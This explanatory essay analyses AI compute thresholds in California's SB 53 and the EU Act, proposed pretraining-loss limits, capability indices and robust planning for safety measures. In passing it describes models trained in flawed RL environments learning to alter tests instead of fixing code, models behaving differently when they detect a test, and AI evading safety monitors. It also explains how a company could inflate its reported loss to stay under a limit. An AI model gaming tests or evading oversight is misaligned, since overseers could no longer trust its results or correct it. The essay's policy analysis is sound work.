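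The gap would be wider for a company that never crossed 10^26, since it would not legally count as a frontier developer. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan considers it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limits on its own pace. It would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. None of the three US thresholds adds up compute across a company's projects.

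McCandlish also said the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules. This is apparently the hack described in CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The state's attorney general blames a lack of safeguards at OpenAI. The lawsuit shows that a state can still try to hold a developer responsible under other laws, but only after the harm.

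Anthropic's disclosure is the company's own account of its models, and other developers may use much more compute. But the disclosure runs against Anthropic's interests, because it gives competitors information that developers normally keep secret, and Anthropic is using it to argue for a threshold that would cover more of its models.

The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. The commenter who guessed at the size of the Claude models replied that this depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival using the new methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.

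### Changing the number

Anthropic supported SB 53 with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

Better algorithms would gradually undo the effect of lowering a compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a fixed threshold corresponds less and less to the capability it was meant to capture, and said that efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets 4.4 years of progress. It offsets 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, as other estimates suggest, and one year if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

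A lower threshold also reaches smaller companies. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many more organisations can afford. Anthropic's proposal avoids most of this burden by applying only to large developers.

Lawmakers could instead index the threshold so that it changes automatically, but they would first have to decide what it is for. A threshold meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger must fall by perhaps a factor of three a year as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the largest few models must rise about fivefold a year as training runs grow. If both started at the same level, they would differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after three years.

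An index also writes a growth rate into law, and the recent revisions changed growth rates. If the law assumes that efficiency triples each year and it actually grows sixfold, the threshold is still eight times too high after three years, though without the index it would be 216 times too high.

### Using a different measure

Effective compute would in principle account for better algorithms, but someone has to estimate how much more efficient those algorithms are. Developers keep the relevant data secret, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured gain depends heavily on the baseline and the scale. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose the comparison that made its methods look least efficient.

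Ord considers a rule with two thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of pretraining for any model, and perhaps 10^24 for a model trained to make good use of long inference. This would have worked well in 2024, when few models could reason at length. Now that developers routinely train models to do so, the lower figure would apply to almost every serious model, so the rule would amount to a single threshold of 10^24.

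Capability tests address the danger most directly. They can detect gains from any source, including ones lawmakers did not foresee. The tests have to allow a realistic amount of inference compute, because with a small token budget they can badly understate what a model can do, as AISI found with cyber tasks. The EU Act's code of practice already requires developers to account for this. According to Ord, the EU could base its classification on capability tests under the existing Act, but California would need a new law.

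The main drawback of capability tests is that nobody can test a model's full capability before training it. Tests also cost money, can miss abilities, and can fail if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. If the law used only capability tests, every developer would have to run them to find out whether the law applied.

### Regulating the developer

Lawmakers could also regulate the company as a whole. Ord thinks this may help with models that companies use only internally, because duties would no longer depend on whether a model is released or on the size of a single training run. California's law does this in part, since a frontier developer keeps that status whatever it trains next. To cover the rest, the law could define large developers by revenue or total research spending and apply its duties to all their capable models.

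Recent proposals in California move in this direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI developers and independent testing throughout training and deployment. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the same plan would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. These are recommendations for future laws and do not yet change SB 53.

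Rules that apply only to large companies do not cover a small company with an efficient training method. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings for SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Falling training costs shorten the time until such models could pose those risks.

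SB 53 gives some criteria for choosing between these options. According to the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page, the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can check. The table also includes whether each option would survive another revision to scaling laws.

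| Option | Known before training? | Can outsiders check? | Would it survive another revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed threshold | Yes | Partly, from chips and running time | Only until methods improve enough |
| Indexed threshold | Yes | Partly, as above | Only if the assumed rate holds |
| Effective compute | Roughly | Hardly, without private data | Only if the formula includes the new input |
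| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Mostly, with realistic budgets |
| Duties on large developers | Yes | Yes, from revenue | Yes, except for small developers |

### Who should be able to revise it

Whatever measure the law uses, someone will need to update it. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold set correctly at one annual review will be three times too high by the next. With quarterly reviews, it would get only about 30% too high. California's annual reports go to the Legislature, which then has to pass a bill, so the delay there is longer than a year.

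A new California bill would give an agency much more freedom to revise compute limits. It would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving companies can devote to AI that improves itself, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). These limits cap research, so they serve a different purpose from SB 53's threshold, but the same procedure could keep a threshold up to date.

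Frequent changes to a threshold cause problems. A training run can take months, so the law might come to cover a run that was exempt when it began. An agency could apply each new figure only to runs that begin later, but this would miss those already under way. The agency could also mistake noise for a change in pace, since a real break can take most of a year to confirm. A legislature could reduce that risk by setting a range in advance, say 10^24 to 10^26, and letting the agency choose within it.

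### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds are meant to easily identify models that deserve a closer look, not to measure danger precisely. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens before the run begins, which gives earlier warning than any capability test. The EU Act's recitals likewise state that developers allocate compute in advance, so they know whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it.

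This is a strong defence of a low threshold with a second stage. Suppose 12 new models exceed 10^26 FLOP and three of them are dangerous, while 40 exceed 10^25 and five are dangerous. Lowering the threshold means examining 28 more models to find two more dangerous ones. If each examination costs $1 million, that is $14 million per additional dangerous model found, which is cheap compared with a catastrophe. Applying full legal duties to all 28 would be much harder to justify.

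The defence works better for the EU's law than for California's. In the EU, the compute threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the Commission can add models below it. SB 53 has no second stage, so a developer's duties depend on whether its model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, however capable or harmless the model is. McCandlish's disclosure is therefore more damaging to California's approach. The EU's safeguard still depends on the Commission learning about a dangerous model below the threshold, and the developer may be the only one with the evidence.

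## Can company safety commitments use a measure that survives the next revision?

Company safety commitments, like laws, depend on a measure that keeps its meaning, even though a company can rewrite its policy faster than a legislature can amend a law. A typical commitment specifies what to measure, a threshold, and what the company will do when a model reaches it. It may also set a condition for continuing. For example, a developer might promise to stop training a model that can carry out certain cyberattacks, and to resume once its security is good enough to prevent theft of the weights.

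A company's safety commitments can use a measure as a signal to retest or as a limit. A signal is something easy to track, such as compute, that triggers expensive tests for dangerous abilities, while a limit determines whether the company may continue at all. A faulty signal delays a test, but the next scheduled test may still catch the problem. A faulty limit is more serious because the company may have promised nothing else that would make it stop.

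### Effective compute as a signal to retest

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold rule but replaced the three-month limit with six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

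If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it doubles in about three months, quadruples in six and grows sixfold in eight. At that rate, Anthropic's two rules from 2024 would call for tests about equally often.

Anthropic defined effective compute by a model's performance. A new pretrained model had four times the effective compute of the old one if it performed as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute. Better algorithms therefore counted, and so would a better split between parameters and data, so the measure could have remained usable after another scaling-law revision like Chinchilla. It was much less suited to reinforcement learning (RL), because it covered only the pretrained model.

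Anthropic's own models show the difference. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical pretraining losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. On the similar public index, Epoch AI found that models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. At that pace, the ten-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet equals more than a year and a half of progress. The fourfold rule probably would not have required a new test after this gain, and only the six-month rule would have.

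The main advantage of a calendar rule is that it needs no scaling law. Its weakness is that models can improve more between tests when progress speeds up. In six months, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind replaced their effective-compute multiples with other rules for when to test. Both frameworks now centre on descriptions of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. One sign of "Critical" self-improvement is that OpenAI can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching one.

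Anthropic had used capability thresholds alongside its fourfold rule from the start. It began using its capability index when it tested Claude Mythos Preview under the policy, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic fits a line to its earlier models' scores and checks how far above the line each new model scores. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

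Anthropic also used effective compute in one of its capability thresholds. By 2025, its policy defined AI research as dramatically accelerated if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. If the true average was 15-fold, two years' growth would be only 225-fold, and a company waiting for 1,000-fold would react too late. A threshold like this depends on an estimate of past progress that later research may revise.

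### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set a limit. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness it. If he is right, a company that tracks loss is tracking the main source of new abilities, whether people or AI systems did the research that lowered it.

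OpenAI has tracked this measure internally since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). On the company's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7.

He also doubts that tests of specific capabilities will be enough. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he says he does not know what the next abilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He expects models to get better at noticing tests and today's auditing methods to become less reliable. A limit on loss would apply even to abilities nobody had thought to test for.

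Companies would not train models below the agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a concrete standard. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

Loss has an advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute, so a compute limit would have treated them alike, while a loss limit could have applied only to Chinchilla, which had the lower loss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

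A loss limit would still work if the pace of progress changed, but companies would have more or less time to prepare. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes almost three years at OpenAI's pace before February 2026 and less than five months at its pace since.

The chosen level is much less well supported than the measure itself. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The 0.68–0.7 range is an extrapolation from one company's models, so a dangerous ability could well appear before models reach it. Several OpenAI employees stressed after publication that the company was not yet making a specific proposal.

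### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit. The first was that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL.

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
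| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace Epoch AI measured for leading reasoning models.

Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that a model's loss usually indicates a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper bound. A model with a low loss is probably quite capable, but one with a higher loss may be more capable still, so loss usually doesn't provide the upper bound that a safety limit needs.

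A limit on loss could still slow progress, even if it can't cap capability. In Ivanov's analysis of 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier. If that pattern held under a limit, capability would rise about 14 points in two years, roughly what the frontier now gains in one.

It might not hold under a binding limit, because the companies in Ivanov's data were free to improve pretraining and RL together. Companies under a limit would put more effort into RL, and capability at a fixed loss could rise faster. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could help build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

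### Making a model look worse than it is

Companies normally want the lowest loss they can get, but a limit would give them a reason to report a higher one. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily raise the loss figure without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Larsen and his co-authors give an extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

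A less obvious way for a developer to raise the reported loss would be to take 10% of the probability from every token and share it equally among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The order of the tokens stays the same, so a model that always picks the likeliest one writes the same text as before. But its loss rises by about −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the true loss were 0.68, the reported loss would be almost 0.79, which is worse than the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems.

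An auditor with access to the model could easily find and undo this. But Larsen's team warns that it may be unclear whether some ordinary design choices count as cheating, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, using an unusual tokenizer, or adding data that happens to raise the loss on the test text.

Even if no one cheats, a more accurate model can have a higher loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 70% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.61. The other is right 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is higher, at 0.93, because each confident mistake adds so much to it.

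Larsen's team would have auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could sabotage its own loss but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. That seems right for capability tests, since a company can get a low score by not trying hard.

#### Comparing companies

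Companies also need to measure loss on a common scale. Suppose company A's tokens average 4 characters and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, or 0.200 per character. Suppose company B's tokens average 3.2 characters and its model has a loss of 0.69 per token, or 0.216 per character. Measured per token, company B appears to have entered Pachocki's 0.68–0.7 range first, although its model is worse at predicting the text.

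Dividing total loss by the number of characters solves this part of the problem, and OpenAI employees said the adjustment would be easy. Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers across all 19 models, and the main result was nearly the same for web text, code and a mixture of other material.

The test text is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The organisation would have to keep the text out of the companies' training data and replace it periodically. Each replacement would shift the scale slightly, so some older models would need to be tested on both versions. This is routine technical work, much easier than accounting for RL.

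### Where the effort would go

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies into more RL, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In RL, a model practises in environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards. If a coding environment lets the model earn the reward by altering the tests instead of fixing the program, training teaches it to cheat. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

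That is a good reason to watch RL closely, but it doesn't show that a limit on pretraining would make AI more dangerous overall. The relevant comparison is between two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and the other with more RL. If the limit also slowed progress by roughly half, companies would have more time to fix their RL environments.

Progress could also build up under a limit, because companies would keep finding better algorithms and buying chips while they waited. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the compute available for a training run grows fivefold, a company that resumed after two years could use 225 times as much effective compute in its next run. With an exponent of 0.15, that would remove more than half of the excess loss in one step. The limit itself would have caused a structural break, and forecasters would have no recent pretraining data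 to help them predict the result.

Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang but still support the limit, because a delay gives safety researchers time even if some of the lost progress returns quickly. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted the search for better pretraining algorithms. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman raised the more basic problem that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Unless that changes, companies will have to choose between waiting indefinitely and lifting the limit on weak evidence.

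### Would several measures work better?

Kaplan wants companies to keep sharing their models' losses but also track other measures. Faisal lists a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The capability score would probably survive the arrival of a new input better than loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming anything about how capability depends on time or training compute. In the version of the method that Epoch AI used for its maths index, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

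σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the standard S-shaped function, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The index rises whenever a model answers harder questions, whether the gain came from pretraining, RL or something new.

It would fail in other ways. If a is 1 and a model's ability is five units above the difficulty of the hardest question, the model answers that question correctly 99.3% of the time. Another unit of ability raises that to 99.8%, which is less than one extra correct answer on a 200-question test. The index therefore stops registering progress unless someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. It also favours the skills that the benchmarks cover. The faster progress that Epoch AI found was concentrated in maths and programming, so a model could become dangerous in biology without its score changing much.

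The points have no natural meaning either. Epoch AI set the scale of its maths index by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and nobody can say in advance what a model with 170 will be able to do. Setting a limit on the index would therefore take the same guesswork as setting one on loss.

Measurement error is more manageable. The public index scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's 142.5 and 149. The 90% interval for o3 is about three points wide, or nearly three months of progress at 14 points a year, so a company would have to act while a model's score was still somewhat below its limit.

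A company also learns a finished model's score only after training it, when the weights already exist and somebody could steal them. Pretraining loss is available earlier, so it seems sensible to use loss as a signal to test and to base the limit on the finished model's capabilities.

Kaplan's other two measures are more closely related to the danger he most wants to avoid, AI improving itself without human oversight, but they are hard to estimate. METR's estimates of the recent acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis. If the company had committed to stop at a twofold acceleration, whether it had to stop could depend on the choice of statistical method.

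A company that uses several measures also has to say how it will combine them. Suppose each of three independent measures has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe one. If the company stops when any one measure raises an alarm, it misses only 0.1% of dangerous models but stops for about 27% of safe ones. If it stops only when all three raise an alarm, it almost never stops for a safe model but misses about 27% of dangerous ones. Real measures overlap, so having three would help less. False alarms would be less disruptive if an alarm from any one measure started a closer investigation and the company decided whether to stop afterwards.

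#### Commitments that limit activity

Companies can also avoid choosing a capability score by limiting their own activity. Under a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Evaluators would have that time to examine the model, whatever had made it more capable.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Companies would log what each group of chips was doing, and auditors would check the logs. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen estimate that good auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

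This limit doesn't depend on how loss relates to capability, so a new input wouldn't make it obsolete. But it slows progress without capping it. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of the company's compute reduces the compute it gets 3.3-fold. If the company's total compute grows fivefold a year, as compute for the largest training runs has, capabilities research would regain its original amount in about nine months. Better algorithms would shorten the delay.

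#### Who takes the measurements

All of these commitments need someone outside the company to check the numbers. In September 2026, frontier companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Apollo, which itself evaluates AI models, wants evaluators to test specific safety claims and publish what they find.

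Kaplan's plan includes such evaluators. Pachocki's essay names no adjudicator, and Larsen and colleagues support his limit only if the adjudicator is reasonable. Evaluators working inside a company may also be the first outsiders to notice that a measure has stopped working, for example if capability rises while loss stays flat.

### How much compute should a test allow?

The result of a capability test also depends on how much compute the model may use on each task. Early reasoning models gained little from using more compute per task than they had used in training, so a company could test at that level and expect to see nearly all the model could do. Tillman argues that compute extrapolation, in which a model keeps improving past that level, makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

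Suppose a company promises not to release a model that succeeds at more than 60% of a set of cyberattacks. The model succeeds at 20% with a million tokens per task, 35% with 10 million and 50% with 100 million. The company tests no further, so the model passes. If the trend continues, the model would cross 60% at about 460 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost an attacker $4,600 for each attempt.

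Testing at every budget an attacker might use is often too expensive. At 10 billion tokens per task, one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost $10 million. The company therefore has to extrapolate, as it does with a scaling law. In this example, continuing the line gives a success rate of 80% at 10 billion tokens, but a plateau just beyond the tested range would leave it near 50%. The company could run a few tasks at a very large budget to find out which estimate is closer.

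The UK's AI Security Institute saw this effect in its cyber tests, where a larger token budget made time horizons several times longer. Tillman expects the most extrapolation in areas such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress. Tests that use a single modest budget are therefore likely to be most misleading for cyberattacks, and perhaps less so in areas where the model gets little feedback.

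The right budget also depends on the threat. A criminal might spend thousands of dollars on an attack, and a government might spend millions. For AI research inside the company, the relevant budget is whatever the company can spend, which may be more than any outside attacker could afford. A commitment should therefore state the budget along with the score, and require results at several budgets so outsiders can see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget tested. Evaluators would learn more if the company also told them how much compute the model used per task in training, since they need that figure to tell how far the model can extrapolate.

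Even a careful result goes out of date. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fivefold a year, the $4,600 attack would cost $920 a year later. Tillman also expects models to extrapolate further as developers get better at managing long contexts and coordinating many agents, and some of those improvements could be added to a model after its release. Companies therefore need to retest released models regularly, even if the models' weights and pretraining loss haven't changed.

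## How can a safety plan work under several possible scaling laws?

A safety team that has chosen its measure still has to act before anyone knows how fast the measure will rise. Teams usually agree on a forecast and then pick the best plan for it, which works badly if the next revision can double the forecast rate. Flood, water supply and climate policy planners have faced similar uncertainty for decades, and some of their methods start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails.

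### Testing a plan against many futures

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on a model or on probabilities. They run a plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and record when it misses its goals. A computer searches for a short description of the failures, such as "demand grows by over 3% a year and the dam is late". Planners revise the plan to cover those cases and test it again. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

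An early study used the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. Its economic model had thirty uncertain inputs, and the analysts kept 1,611 combinations of input values as possible futures. Every combination reproduced the historical record from 1950 to 2000, yet projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. (Scaling laws with different loss floors can likewise fit the same training runs equally well but give different forecasts.) A tax combined with a subsidy held up well across the 1,611 futures.

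*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied the method to AI and the economy, testing 81 packages of incentives for automation in thousands of scenarios. All the best packages strongly rewarded improvements to processes that firms had already automated. The study concerns growth and inequality, not catastrophic risk, but a safety team could test triggers and budgets in the same way.

Assumption-based planning takes less work because it needs no simulation. Planners list a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, meaning those whose failure would make the plan fail, and identify which could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they can try to make the assumption hold, prepare for its failure, or watch for signs that it is failing. If a company plans to finish a monitoring method before models can do 40-hour tasks, the doubling time for task length is a load-bearing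 assumption, and recent history shows that it can fail. The company may also be assuming that the monitor can read the next model's reasoning.

### Conditions instead of dates

In 2006 Dutch scientists published new climate scenarios, and the government had to update regulations and plans that relied on the old ones. It wanted a method that depended less on any one set of scenarios, so Dutch researchers worked out the conditions under which each measure stops being good enough. One flood defence might cope with a sea-level rise of one metre and another with two. New scenarios change the expected date of a one-metre rise, but not what the defence can withstand.

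A company can write its safety plan the same way. If its access controls are adequate for models with time horizons up to 100 hours, a revised scaling law changes only the date when they stop being adequate. The exception is a new input that changes the limit itself, for example by letting a model find attacks the controls were not designed to stop.

The Dutch method, now called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, arranges measures in sequences. Planners carry out some at once, keep others available, and choose indicators to monitor, called signposts. When a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger point, they start the next measure, early enough to finish it before the current one fails. Damage is often a poor signpost because it depends on rare extreme events. A slower underlying trend can give earlier and more reliable warning. An AI company that waited for a serious incident before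 strengthening its safeguards would have the same problem.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal to build exploratory modeling tools for AI policy groups, warns that signposts may leave no time to prepare. Companies and governments keep important information secret for as long as they can, so outsiders may see a signpost only when they already need to respond.

### How early a trigger has to fire

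Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build and has to be ready before models reach a dangerous time horizon. The time horizon keeps growing during the work. If the work takes L months and the horizon doubles every d months, the trigger has to be at

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

The trigger has to be set 2.4 times below the dangerous level if the doubling time is seven months, and 5.7 times below if it is 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated. The table assumes, for illustration, that danger begins at 167 hours, or about one working month. The bottom row shows the result if the pace doubles again.

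| Doubling time | Margin needed for nine months' warning | Trigger | Warning from a 2.4-fold margin | Warning from a 5.7-fold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4-fold | 68 hours | 9 months | 17.5 months |
| 3.6 months | 5.7-fold | 30 hours | 4.6 months | 9 months |
| 1.8 months | 32-fold | 5 hours | 2.3 months | 4.5 months |

A team that set its margin for the slower pace would get only about 4.6 months' warning at the faster one. Preparing for the faster pace would be a less serious mistake if progress slowed. The team would finish 8.5 months early, but it would have spent the money sooner, and perhaps on a design that later models make obsolete.

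Public models have already reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. In this example, they passed the five-hour trigger long ago, and the 30-hour trigger is about two weeks away at the current pace. A team that thinks the pace might double again should start building now.

The margins also depend on the company noticing as soon as a model crosses the trigger. If it tests only every three months, it could notice three months late, which would raise the margin needed at a 3.6-month doubling time from 5.7-fold to tenfold. A model that doubles the time horizon in one jump removes another 3.6 months of warning.

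Because the margin depends only on the ratio of L to d, a team that halves its building time can handle twice the pace with the same margin. If it completes the design and hiring in advance and the remaining work takes four and a half months, a 5.7-fold margin is enough even at a doubling time of 1.8 months. With that margin, the trigger comes too late only if the remaining work takes longer than two and a half doublings. Analysts using robust decision making look for short descriptions of failure like this one, which holds whether the pace changed because of pretraining, reinforcement learning or something new.

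### Buying time by delaying a model

A developer that gets too little warning can still hold back its next model. In the example, a team with 4.6 months' warning and nine months of work to do would need to delay the model by 4.4 months. Anthropic's recent delay shows how hard it is to hold a model back that long.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

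The delay follows from the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that companies should slow capability gains so risk prevention can keep up. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so by January it should have better methods to use in that run. Two or three days would cover about 2% of the shortfall in the example.

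The delay still helps the security team despite the small estimate, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. The team gets the full six weeks to prepare for this particular model, but a government preparing for dangerous capabilities from any company gains almost no time.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to research better ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up as AI takes over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. This is a larger effect than the training delay's because the waiting period applies to every new frontier model and slows the research itself. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and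 automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would be a real sacrifice. Lifland's main criticism is that the whole approach is too modest, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement.

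### Comparing plans by regret

Planners also have to decide when to spend a limited safety budget. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society unprotected.

The table below compares three ways to spend the same budget in those three futures. The scores are invented and represent how much risk each plan reduces. Spending now scores best if progress speeds up, but much of the early work is wasted if progress stalls and methods change. Spending evenly suits a steady trend. The reserve plan funds some work immediately and holds back the rest until a trigger releases it. The number in brackets is the plan's regret, or how far it falls short of the best plan for that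 future.

| Plan | Progress speeds up | Trend holds | Progress stalls | Largest regret | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 80 (0) | 60 (20) | 30 (40) | 40 | 57 |
| Spend evenly | 45 (35) | 80 (0) | 60 (10) | 35 | 62 |
| Hold a reserve | 60 (20) | 70 (10) | 70 (0) | 20 | 67 |

Expected value weights a plan's score in each future by that future's probability, so with equal probabilities it is the average in the last column. Minimax regret selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest, without using probabilities. Robust decision making often counts the futures in which a plan does well enough. If "well enough" means a regret of 20 or less, the reserve does well enough in all three futures and each of the other plans does in two. The reserve ranks first under all three rules, but fairly small changes to the assumptions put a different plan first.

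| Changed assumption | Best expected value | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that progress speeds up | Spend now | Hold a reserve |
| 60% chance that the trend holds | Spend evenly | Hold a reserve |
| 25% chance that nobody acts on the trigger | Spend evenly | Spend evenly |
| Reserve is slow to spend, so it scores 40 if progress speeds up | Spend evenly | Spend evenly |
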